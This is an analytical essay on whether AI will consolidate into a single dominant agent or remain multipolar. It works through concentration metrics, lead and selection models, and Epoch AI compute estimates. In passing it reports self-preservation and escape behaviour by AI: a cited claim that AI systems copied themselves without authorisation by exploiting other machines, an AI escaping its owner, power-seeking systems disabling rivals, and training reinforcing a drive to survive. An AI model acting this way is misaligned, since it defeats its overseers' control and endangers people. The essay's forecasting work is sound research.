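# Is AI converging on one agent or staying multipolar? What to measure and how to update

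## What the two forecasts say

Today's many AI systems are built by different companies and used by different people and organisations, and nobody is in charge of them all. Forecasters disagree about whether this will last. Some expect the systems to become one dominant agent, or the instruments of one. Others expect the world to stay multipolar, with several independent centres of power, none able to override the rest. These outcomes call for different preparations. With one dominant agent, nearly everything depends on its goals and on who shapes them beforehand, whereas how agents bargain, compete and restrain one another matters more if many remain.

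### Bostrom's singleton

The first outcome is called a singleton. In set theory, a singleton is a set with exactly one member. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can, at a minimum, prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

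Whether an agent has both powers depends on who else is within reach. A government of the whole Earth would fail Bostrom's test if independent space colonies could challenge it, and several singletons could share the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. Likewise, a company with nearly all of the world's AI business would not be a singleton while some government could tax it, break it up or seize its data centres. Market share is only evidence about who might one day acquire the two powers.

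The definition doesn't specify what form the agency takes. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine strong enough that nobody could thwart its plans. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would also count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code that requires its followers to favour one another could have the same effect. Once enough people followed it and could monitor one another, the holdouts would benefit from joining too, and the code could spread to everyone.

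A singleton could contain many kinds of agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, so discreetly that the inhabitants would hardly notice it.

Because the idea is so broad, counting agents cannot settle whether a singleton exists. A thousand AI systems with a thousand owners could amount to a singleton if their values were close enough, and a busy, varied economy could continue under one.

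According to Bostrom, any singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a scramble for resources in space. He does not conclude that a singleton would be good. In a world of many states, a state with ruinous policies may lose ground to its rivals, lose people to emigration, or learn from better-run neighbours. None of these correctives would operate under a bad singleton.

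### The hypothesis and its evidence

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2005 he thought this "more likely true than not". His main historical evidence is a trend towards higher levels of social organisation, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states, and now regional alliances and international institutions. If the trend continues far enough, it ends with one agency at the top.

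The last steps of that trend are the weakest. Bostrom calls the League of Nations and the United Nations the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, and notes that both grew out of world wars. But neither came close to having the two powers he describes. So far history has produced larger states and, above them, institutions that the largest states can ignore when it suits them. Someone who expects the world to stay multipolar can accept every step in Bostrom's list except the last.

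A singleton could also form more directly, if an agency with a decisive lead in AI used that lead to stop anyone else from catching up. Bostrom expected better surveillance, reliable lie detection and better communications to help a singleton form, and wider use of cryptography to hinder the kinds that rely on strong central control. He also thought a singleton might last forever, because the same security technologies could suppress any challenge from within.

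The hypothesis gets much of its force from the claim that a multipolar order can end at any time but a singleton never ends. If that is true, even small risks add up. A constant 1 percent chance per decade that a singleton forms comes to about 63 percent over a thousand years. A forecaster who rejects this conclusion has to expect stable multipolarity, meaning a multipolar order that lasts because leads erode or because rivals can hold their own. The existence of many powers today is not enough to support that expectation. A weakness of the hypothesis is that it predicts a singleton only "eventually," so no single decade of continued rivalry could refute it.

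### One analogy, opposite conclusions

Both camps also draw on the biological theory of major evolutionary transitions, which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out in 1995. In such a transition, formerly independent living units become parts of a new, larger individual. Genes that once replicated separately joined into chromosomes and genomes. Two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell from which plants and animals descend, and some of these cells later formed bodies. In a few insect lineages, whole animals became parts of a colony. According to *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015), a group completes the transition only when its members can no longer reproduce outside it and have almost no conflict with one another.

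AI could converge on a single agent because AI systems may be able to coordinate more closely than people can. Human minds exchange information slowly, so each person needs a full set of mental abilities. Companies and armies combine many minds, but the difficulty of coordinating them limits how large any one organisation can grow. AI systems are less limited in both respects. People can copy them exactly and link them at high speed, and the systems may come to exchange skills the way computer programs load shared code. If coordination becomes easy enough, competition favours whichever cluster of systems pools its abilities most completely. The members of the resulting "supermind" could be as varied and specialised as liver cells and neurons, but they would have lost the power to hold resources, choose goals or control their own updates.

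The argument makes some large assumptions. A supermind has to gain more from absorbing other minds than from trading with them, and it has to reproduce internally whatever made those minds useful. Some advantages are hard to absorb. People follow a head of state's orders because of the office, and a cleverer rival who issued the same orders would not be obeyed. Weaker agents might also ally against the strongest one while they still could. And the merging might stop at several superminds instead of one.

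In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) start from the same biology but expect the opposite. They call the picture of a single mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social life rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy then built it into institutions. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy, so that the system was, in a functional sense, more intelligent than the scribe. They expect AI to extend this sequence, with billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents forming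 something more like a growing city than a single mind.

Their evidence from current technology concerns reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The researchers found that these chains in two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, resembled debates between distinct perspectives, with questions and corrections. When they strengthened this conversational pattern, accuracy on hard problems improved. The pattern also grew in models whose training rewarded only correct answers.

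This is evidence about how reasoning works, but it does little to separate the two forecasts. The debates take place inside one model, and whoever runs that model can stop all the participants at once. Evans and colleagues, whose essay also ran in *Science*, describe agents that copy themselves, assign the copies subtasks and recombine the results. Someone who expects a supermind would describe its inner workings in much the same way, and Bostrom's singleton could also consist of many agents. The forecasts disagree about whether the many parts will answer to one final authority. On that point, Evans and colleagues rely more on a principle of good government than on a finding. They want power to check power, with AI systems in one branch of government auditing those in another and in private companies. That principle is a reason to build a plural order, but it doesn't show whether anyone will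 build one.

The forecasts also depend heavily on the choice of precedents. The argument for plurality relies on human language and institutions, which are doubtful cases of a major transition. Szathmáry includes them in his list of transitions, but West and colleagues say humans have not made one, because people can still live and reproduce outside any particular group and still have plenty of conflicts within it. Evans and colleagues therefore arrive at a society because they use cases in which the members remained individuals, while the argument for a supermind leads to an organism because it is based on cells and bodies.

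Another biologist, Rainey (2023), uses the theory in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* to argue that people and AI could instead fuse into a new kind of individual. Inheritance would require only that parents pass copies of their AI's algorithms to their children's devices. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a later version that Rainey developed with Michael Hochberg, in which humans would supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the information hub.

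In a darker version, Szathmáry, with Viktor Müller and Luc Steels, warns of AI systems that evolve by Darwinian selection and end up replacing or dominating humans. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, their central reason is that any imperfect attempt to control how such systems reproduce will favour the ones that escape control, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In a published commentary, Boudry accepted that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought they had overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. Even if they are right about the danger, many competing lineages of AI could replace or dominate humans without a singleton emerging.

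A more basic reason the analogy cannot decide the question is that transitions in biology produce larger individuals but have never produced only one. According to *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, life made the step from single cells to multicellular organisms at least 25 separate times. Koonin (2016), in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, adds that simple forms persist alongside complex ones, as bacteria do alongside animals. If AI systems did merge as cells did, the nearest biological precedent would suggest a population of superminds rather than a single one.

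Getting from there to a singleton also requires that the first to arrive can shut out the rest. Something similar may have happened in biology. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) reviews cases in which an early success may have blocked later ones, because the first lineage had occupied the niche or changed the environment that made its own origin possible. But the winner in such cases is a lineage of countless competing organisms, and the blocking can be partial. Bacteria evolved the use of light for energy at least twice, by different chemical routes. One modelling study concluded that each route is efficient in a way the other cannot match, so neither group could take over the whole niche. People will have to study AI itself to find out whether it has trade-offs of that kind or whether general intelligence beats every specialist.

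### Three things that can concentrate

Looking at AI requires some care about what to look for, because "concentrated" can mean several things. In October 2024 the researcher Richard Ngo proposed that people stop asking whether AI takeoff, the period when AI capabilities rise very quickly, will be fast or slow. He preferred to ask whether it will be concentrated in one organisation in one country or distributed over many. Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, a post of 21 October on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that the question runs together three different matters:

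- Development: how few actors build the most advanced models.
- Service provision: how few actors host those models and offer access to them.
- Control: how few actors decide what the AI systems actually do.

AI development can be concentrated without control being concentrated, and vice versa. Suppose three companies train every frontier model, meaning the most capable general models of the day, and each sells access to millions of customers. A hospital uses a model to summarise patient records, two rival banks use the same model to compete with each other, and a novelist uses it to check a plot. Control is then dispersed despite the highly concentrated development, because the customers set the tasks and pursue unrelated or opposed ends. Conversely, dozens of companies could build advanced models and a single government could take command of all of them.

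In 2024, Barnett read the evidence as showing that development was becoming concentrated, service provision was probably consolidating, and control remained widely spread. He concluded that having few developers does not by itself mean that all powerful AI systems will merge into one agent with one goal, because that fear is about control.

A LessWrong reader of *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* objected that one of the three kinds of concentration leads to the next. Whoever holds the hardware or software can cut everyone else off during a takeoff, and the reader expected them to do so. Barnett answered with the example of rented servers. Amazon could have the final say over any machine it hosts, but it depends on its customers' money, so it gives them wide discretion over what they run. Contracts and laws could protect users further, as they protect bank depositors. Barnett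 granted that observers might misjudge who has real control, because a government that could nationalise AI by passing a law might have held it all along.

The reply preserves the distinction but shows how hard control is to measure. Anyone can observe who gives AI systems their everyday instructions, but Bostrom's two powers concern who prevails when the user, the provider and the state want different things, and that may stay hidden until they clash. The comparison with Amazon also holds only as long as the provider needs its customers. A company that could earn more by using its AI systems itself than by renting them out would have much less reason to leave control with anyone else.

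## Turn each forecast into predictions that can fail

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that a singleton will form "eventually," so nothing that happens this decade can refute it. The claim that the world will stay multipolar can't be refuted either if its defenders may count any surviving rival, however weak, as an independent power. To make either forecast testable, a forecaster has to specify what to measure, by what date, and what level of concentration would confirm or refute it.

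The last of these matters because no sharp line separates the two outcomes. The online essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats them as ends of a wide spectrum, with a single superintelligent system under one global authority at the unipolar extreme. Most worlds people can imagine for the next few years lie in between. If one company held 70 percent of the world's AI capacity and a dozen small rivals held the rest, both camps could claim their forecast was right unless they had agreed on a threshold beforehand.

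Some existing forecasts are partly testable. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, requires many AI systems with different goals, each with only part of the power to decide and act, and none able to destroy or control the others. This must last "for a significant amount of time", so Wu sets a threshold but no date. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, forecasts a direction without a threshold. It expects that the AI industry may become more multipolar and probably more fragmented, making it harder for one or two actors to dominate. It bases this on four trends that accelerated in 2025 and early 2026, including a boom in defence technology and in AI products with both civilian and military uses. Anyone can check whether those trends continue, but even a small drop in the leader's share would make the industry "more multipolar",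 and an industry can fragment while one government gains power over all of it.

One version that could fail is that by the end of 2029, one controller will direct more than half of the world's AI computing capacity, and every rival's best model will be at least a year behind. The numbers are arbitrary. If either condition isn't met by then, the forecast was wrong, though Bostrom's hypothesis could still be true. Someone who doesn't expect a single agent until 2060 can still make a forecast for 2029 by stating how far along the process should be by then.

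### Choose what to count

We could count models, companies, states or controllers, meaning whoever or whatever decides what an AI system does. The choice can reverse the conclusion about whether AI is converging on one agent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses states, and warns that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn international anarchy, in which no authority stands above the states, into a hierarchy. On that view, three competing companies under one government's command count as one power. If an AI system escaped from its owner and acted for itself, a count of companies or states would miss it.

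Suppose ten AI models each do a tenth of the work. Two companies own three models each, and two others own two each. Two governments then each take control of one three-model company and one two-model company. The world now has ten poles if we count models, but only two if we count who controls them.

Real shares are rarely this even, so a plain count gives too much weight to tiny actors. The usual remedy is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* defines as the sum of the squared market shares. With shares s₁, s₂ and so on in percent:

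HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A single firm with the whole market scores 100², or 10,000. The effective number of actors is easier to picture. It is the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same HHI:

effective number = 10,000 / HHI

This is the same as dividing one by the sum of squared shares written as fractions. Political scientists count parties in a parliament the same way. For the imaginary world, the results are:

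| Unit | Shares (percent) | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | ten of 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Company | 30, 30, 20, 20 | 2,600 | 3.8 |
| Controller | 50, 50 | 5,000 | 2 |

If one of the two controllers grew to a 90 percent share, the HHI would rise to 8,200 and the effective number of controllers would fall to 1.2, but a plain count would still be two.

The Department of Justice calls a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800, and treats a rise of more than 100 points as significant. These thresholds are meant to protect competition between firms and work poorly for identifying a singleton. A world with five equal superpowers would be multipolar, yet its HHI of 2,000 would count as highly concentrated. The index is more useful for tracking change. When two actors with shares of a and b percent combine, it rises by 2ab, so a merger of two 10 percent actors adds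 200 points.

Neither number reveals whether a leader can keep its position. For that, a forecaster also needs the lag, meaning how many months earlier the leader had reached the follower's present level. If L(t) is the leader's best score at time t and F(t) is the follower's, then

lag = t − s, where s is the first date on which L(s) reached F(t)

Anyone who predicts that the leader will "pull away" has to say whether its lead will grow in months or in points, because the two can move in opposite directions. If the leader first scores 150 in June and a follower reaches 150 in December, the follower is six months behind. A leader that gains 2 points a month is then 12 points ahead. If its pace doubles to 4 points a month and the lag shrinks to four months, the gap grows to 16 points.

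### Four routes to one agent

Forecasts of a single agent rely on at least four mechanisms. Bostrom described versions of three: a decisive lead, a code of conduct that binds agents together, and a convergence of values. The fourth is selection, in which competition eliminates every way of acting except the best one. Each mechanism requires different conditions and should produce different evidence within one to three years.

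| Route | What must be true | What should be visible in one to three years | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project gains a decisive lead | A lead feeds its own growth, and the leader can withstand or prevent every rival's response | Followers' lag grows over several generations of models, while the leader's research and investment speed up relative to theirs | Followers match each advance in a steady or shrinking number of months, and rivals can still retaliate |
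| Selection favours one best policy | The same policy wins whatever rivals do, and one agent can reproduce whatever independent specialists offer | General systems replace independent specialists in one field after another, and the specialists do not come back | Specialists keep their customers at equal cost, and widely used systems lose ground to rivals designed to exploit their weaknesses |
| Agents merge or coordinate | Agents can check one another's promises, and they gain more by acting as one than by trading | Agents with different owners make lasting commitments to one another and keep them against their owners' wishes | Agents' coalitions break up after each task, and agents of rival owners go on competing |
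| Models and values converge | Capable systems reach the same goals despite different training, and those goals do not set them against one another | Models from different developers increasingly agree on contested choices, even where their owners' interests conflict | Models' values keep following each developer's training or each customer's instructions |

One route is enough for a singleton. Evidence against a decisive lead therefore makes a singleton less likely, but agents could still merge.

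### When a lead becomes decisive

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. This definition is close to Bostrom's two powers. For a country to gain this advantage through AI, a small initial lead would have to compound into a large one, and the country would have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to a level it could bear. Against a nuclear power, reducing the harm that far would require meeting many demanding technical conditions.

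Optimists about such leads expect AI development to reach a threshold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this as a "phase change", after which the leader can keep its lead forever or even extend it. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be enough if AI capabilities rise fast, because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones.

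*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives three reasons to doubt that the leader in AI would gain a decisive advantage. Very advanced AI might be decisive against today's AI but not against systems only slightly behind it. Military strength may continue to depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones. A country that expects to fall behind may resort to sabotage or missile strikes while the leader is still vulnerable. The paper does accept that a lead could grow quickly if each AI system finds more efficient ways to train the next and the gains do not shrink with each step.

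Two models turn this disagreement into quantities. In the first, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, imagine two power-seeking AI systems. The first would like to disable the second before it can protect itself. Both need the same time to become capable of acting, but the second starts later. The first therefore wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

In this model, the speed of takeoff does not affect the result, because the time that both systems need to become capable cancels out. The lag matters a great deal, but only relative to the times needed to prepare an attack and a defence. Suppose followers are seven months behind. If an attack takes two years to prepare and a defence takes one, the followers are safe, because 24 months is longer than 19. If an attack takes a week, they lose even if they can build a defence instantly. In one of the paper's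 examples, a single winner is almost certain with an average lag of 60 days (or any other unit), an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the probability of a single winner is about 0.3 percent.

The paper tentatively argues that attacks will be quicker than defences. In cybersecurity, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, and when both sides invest little, they are unlikely to find the same flaws. With enough investment, the defender may find nearly all of them, which could shift the advantage to the defender. A leader might also choose not to attack if it would lose valuable trade or face retaliation after a failed attempt.

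More rivals make a single winner less likely, since the attacker has to divide its resources and beat them all. If each attack had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the chance of beating ten rivals would be only about 35 percent. In practice the outcomes would probably be correlated, because the same technical lead would help in every attack, so the drop would be smaller.

The second model concerns economic growth. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, modelled a leading and a following economic bloc to find out when an early lead in AI fades and when it feeds on itself. In the simplest version, which has no shortage of hardware and in which investment adjusts quickly, two gaps matter. One is the gap in the quality of AI technology, x, and the other is the gap in how widely each bloc uses it, z. Once the initial head start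 is over, they change as follows (in simplified notation):

change in x = −e₁x + f₁z

change in z = f₂x − e₂z

The e terms are rates of erosion, as rivals imitate and catch up. The f terms are rates of feedback, as wider use produces experience that improves the technology and better technology encourages wider use. If both gaps would erode when left alone, they close when e₁e₂ is greater than f₁f₂ and grow when it is smaller. For example, if both erosion rates are 0.2 a year, each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. With feedback terms of 0.1, the lead fades because 0.04 is greater than 0.01. With feedback terms of 0.9, which Sytsma used to illustrate a "flywheel", the lead grows because 0.04 is less than 0.81. If better AI directly speeds up AI research enough to make e₁ negative, the lead grows regardless of the feedback from use.

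A leader can also reinvest its higher income in hardware faster than followers can. Sytsma ran simulations over wide ranges of assumptions about all these forces. The lead faded in 20 to 24 percent of runs, with little difference between head starts of three months and two years. Longer head starts did produce larger leads. When investment adjusted quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46 percent of runs with the shorter head start and 62 percent with the longer one. About 96 percent of these extreme cases involved AI that accelerated its own improvement.

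The percentages depend on the assumptions Sytsma sampled, so they are not real-world probabilities. The finding about head starts is more useful. If it is right, observers who measure only the length of the lead are tracking the wrong thing. Sytsma recommends tracking the strength of the feedback: how fast use is spreading, how intensely the leader invests in hardware, and how much the models improve with use.

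Even a runaway economic lead would not by itself create a singleton. The model omits alliances and other political responses, and its linear equations let a gap grow without limit, though stronger catch-up might hold it at some very large size. Sytsma says that economic dominance does not settle whether the leader could coerce anyone. Wu argues that rivals need only enough technology to resist, which usually takes less time to acquire than the means to dominate. Wu cites the atomic bomb, which the United States first exploded in July 1945, after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938. The United States did not gain control of the world.

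### Whether selection leaves one winner

AI could converge through selection even without an ambitious leader. Companies drop AI systems that perform badly and copy those that perform well. If they do this ruthlessly enough, only one kind of system may remain. A simple model shows when this would happen.

Call an agent's complete rule for what to do in every situation its policy, written π. Let S(π) be how well the policy does under selection, and let β be the strength of the selection. After selection, each policy's share of the population is proportional to

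exp(βS(π))

The ratio between the shares of two policies is therefore exp(β × the difference in their scores). Even a small difference becomes overwhelming if β is large enough. With three policies that score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, the shares are:

| Strength of selection | Policy A (1.0) | Policy B (0.9) | Policy C (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 39.8% | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| β = 10 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
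| β = 100 | 99.995% | 0.005% | practically 0 |

Under weak selection all three survive. As β grows without limit, everything collapses onto A.

Some variety can survive even then. Two policies may tie for first place, as specialists in different niches might. Policies can also differ in ways that don't affect the score, just as renaming a variable doesn't change a program's speed. If selection is slightly weaker, near-ties survive too. If the score drops by ½λd² at a distance d from the best policy, then tolerating a loss of ε allows policies up to √(2ε/λ) away. If the peak is a quarter as sharp, that distance doubles.

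The more important reason is that scores may depend on which other systems are in use. If most banks used the same AI system, criminals would concentrate on its weaknesses, and a bank with an unusual system would be safer. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. It helps explain why many species of plankton coexist even though they compete for the same light.

Suppose that there are only two policies, and that the advantage of A over B is 0.6 − x, where x is A's own share. A does better while it is rare and worse once it exceeds 60 percent. The same exponential rule now settles where

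x / (1 − x) = exp(β(0.6 − x))

For β = 1 the solution is about 52 percent, for β = 10 it is about 57 percent, and as β grows without limit it approaches 60 percent. Stronger selection pushes the population towards a particular mixture and penalizes any departure from it more heavily. So a forecaster cannot infer a single winner from fierce competition alone. This kind of selection doesn't guarantee a stable mixture either. In a population that plays rock-paper-scissors, paper players take over once everyone plays rock, and then scissors players take over from them.

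An important exception is a trait that raises an agent's score whatever its rivals do. Agents with less of it no longer benefit from being rare, so the balancing effect disappears and selection again favours a single optimum, which is as much of the trait as possible. General intelligence might be such a trait. People cannot outrun a tiger or outswim a dolphin, but they have built cars and submarines. If a more intelligent agent can use every strategy available to a less intelligent one, and others too, it should do at least as well everywhere.

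For that to hold at every level, extra intelligence must remain worth the chips and energy it uses, and a very capable generalist must be able to match every narrower specialist. The strategies must also be available to newcomers, and some aren't, such as those that rely on a head of state's authority. Recent history supports the exception more than many people expected, since large general models have taken over translation, coding and other tasks that dedicated systems used to do. But this history covers a few years and a limited range of abilities, so it doesn't show that the pattern will continue indefinitely.

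Even if intelligence wins everywhere, specialists could survive as parts of a supermind, so the number of specialised systems is a poor test. The useful question is whether specialists can remain independent, which depends on what one may call the internalisation gap:

internalisation gap = benefit of a mind as an independent agent − benefit a larger mind can recover by absorbing or simulating it

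Suppose an independent medical AI firm produces discoveries worth 100 to a much larger AI system that trades with it. If the larger system could build an internal copy also worth 100, the gap would be zero, and trade would give it no reason to leave the firm independent. If the copy would be worth only 80, because the firm tries ideas the larger system would never think to fund, the gap is 20, and trading is better than absorbing the firm as long as the larger system keeps more than 80 after paying for the discoveries.

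This gives two conflicting predictions. If the gap is close to zero and selection is strong, specialists with their own money, goals and control over their own updates should become rare, while specialised components multiply inside a few large systems. If the gap is substantial, independent specialists should persist even as general models improve. An observer could follow a fixed set of fields, such as medical imaging and chip design, for one to three years and record how often an independent specialist beats the best general system at equal cost, and how long each specialist's advantage lasts after a new general model appears. Easier communication between AI systems won't show which prediction is right, since it helps general systems both absorb specialists and trade with them.

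The selection route is also missing a last step, from uniform agents to a singleton. If every company ended up with a copy of the same best policy, there would be one kind of agent but many controllers, with each copy pursuing its owner's profit. A singleton would still require the copies to cooperate or one controller to take them over.

### Whether agents join forces or come to agree

The merging route depends on AI systems coordinating more easily than people do. An AI system could send a copy of itself where a pharaoh had to trust an ambitious general. Separate systems might even merge, for example by building a successor with a compromise goal, as the computer engineer Wei Dai has proposed.

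Wu assumes that the parts of an AI system share its interests completely, so that "betrayal will never happen". The whole route depends on something like this being true. Copies that learn from different experiences may drift apart, and one that began to reproduce for its own benefit would harm the larger mind as a cancer cell harms a body. If drift is common, the larger mind has to monitor its parts and saves less on coordination. Cooperation may also be temporary. Slime mould cells live separately, gather into a single body to reproduce, and disperse again. A swarm of AI agents that assembles for one project and dissolves afterwards would look much the same, and would be weak evidence of a merger.

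Two AI systems that converge on identical values can still fight. If each wants its own owner to be the richest company in the world, their values have the same wording but their goals are incompatible. For shared values to produce a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, the systems have to want the same state of the world, regardless of who brings it about. Checking only whether two models give similar answers to moral questions won't show whether they do. A better test would give the models' owners opposed interests and check whether the models still favour the same outcome.

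Similarity alone can also support the rival forecast. Wu expects training to reinforce a drive to survive in many separate AI projects, which would make the resulting systems similar in behaviour and ability. Wu concludes that none could defeat the others, so they would reach a stalemate. Rising similarity between models could therefore indicate either one shared agency or a lasting balance of power, depending on whether the systems share one goal or each has its own survival as a goal.

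### What makes an indicator usable

That kind of ambiguity rules out many popular signs. An indicator is worth following if it can be tracked over time, it changes before the outcome it is meant to predict, and the rival forecasts imply different paths for it.

Who has final control over AI systems fails the first test, because it may stay hidden until there is a conflict. The appearance of an AI system that no government can shut down fails the second, because by then it may be too late to prepare. The number of AI agents fails the third, because both camps can expect it to reach the trillions.

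The lag behind the leading model is a better indicator. Observers can estimate it repeatedly, and a project on its way to a decisive lead should pull ahead before it can disable its rivals. Someone who expects stable multipolarity because leads erode should predict a flat or falling lag, while someone who expects a runaway project should predict a rising one. A forecaster who thinks rivals can defend themselves from far behind should not treat a moderate rise as evidence against multipolarity, and should say so before the rise occurs. Observing a rise should hardly change anyone's mind if the two sides gave it similar chances, such as 60 and 50 percent.

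Forecasters will need observable proxies for control, such as who can change a model's parameters, who can cut off its computing power, and which government could legally order either. Any of these may mislead in a crisis, so it is safer to compute the effective number of controllers several ways, for instance once with companies as the final authority and once with the states that could command them. In the imaginary world of ten models, those two counts were 3.8 and 2. A forecast that holds under one count but fails under the other depends on an assumption about whether companies or states would win a conflict over control, and the forecaster should state that assumption.

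## Measure who controls frontier compute

The power to cut off an AI system's computing capacity is the proxy for control that outsiders can measure best. Developers need huge numbers of specialised chips to train advanced models and run them for customers, which fill large buildings, draw a lot of electricity and appear in company accounts. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. A chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

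### Owning, renting and using

The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but it rents many of them out and needs others for search and advertising, so its AI lab, Google DeepMind, gets perhaps half.

It is sometimes hard to say who owns the compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a company that exists only to borrow money, buy over a gigawatt's worth of Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The chip supplier Broadcom guarantees most of the debt and could take over the lease if Anthropic stopped paying. Anthropic now decides how the chips are used, but in a crisis that control could pass to Broadcom or to whoever bought the chips.

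Ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Google alone had about 25 percent, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that was in TPUs, which Google designs itself. If the other four companies split their 46 percent evenly, the HHI would be at least 1,150. Any uneven split would raise it, so the effective number of owners was at most about nine.

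The rise in the five companies' joint share from 63 to 71 percent is weaker evidence for a single winner than it looks. Their joint share can grow without any one of them pulling ahead, and all except Meta rented capacity to others through cloud businesses.

### Five developers and their error bars

Measuring who uses compute gives a different picture. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity that five leading US developers had for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. Each estimate has an interval that Epoch AI considers 90 percent likely to contain the true figure.

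| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts of power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
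| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Known chip counts at its data centres |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that the evidence for these figures varies a lot in quality. OpenAI's figure converts disclosed electrical power into chips, using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A second method, based on the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives nearly the same result, 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI had reasons to make its competitor look small. The DeepMind figure multiplies three estimates. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, roughly 69 percent of them were running, and DeepMind could use perhaps 46 percent of those. The 46 percent is based partly on Google's statement that about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business,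 but is otherwise largely guesswork. For Meta, Epoch AI calls its split between the AI lab and the recommendation systems "pretty rough".

The medians add up to 6,127,000. With each developer's percentage share of that total, the HHI is

28.45² + 25.84² + 19.42² + 16.26² + 10.04² ≈ 2,220

and the effective number is 10,000 / 2,220, or about 4.5. The five were almost as evenly matched as five equal developers would be. (The documentation has a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000, which lowers the HHI by less than 10 points.)

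For comparison, the documentation also gives rougher medians for the end of 2024: 420,000 for DeepMind, 384,000 for OpenAI, 248,000 for Meta, 209,000 for Anthropic and 203,000 for xAI. The HHI for these figures is about 2,190, and the effective number is 4.6. The five developers roughly quadrupled their combined capacity in a year, but concentration among them hardly changed.

The ranking is much less certain. With the other developers' estimates held at their medians, DeepMind could have ranked anywhere from first to third and Meta from second to fifth. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical in percentage terms, DeepMind had nearly a 40 percent chance of being ahead of OpenAI. But overlapping intervals can exaggerate the uncertainty. Anthropic's interval overlaps OpenAI's, yet Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI had more compute, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50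 percent more money that year.

Uncertainty in the estimates affects the effective number less than the ranking. The effective number ranges from about 3.6 for the most unequal combination of values inside the intervals, with DeepMind at its maximum and everyone else at their minimum, to just under 4.9 for the most equal. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that no single developer dominated this group at the end of 2025, without knowing which one was the largest.

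### The rest of the world's chips

The analysis so far considers only the five developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. The rest runs recommendation systems, open-weight models, image and video generators, smaller developers' models, and work in fields such as biology and robotics.

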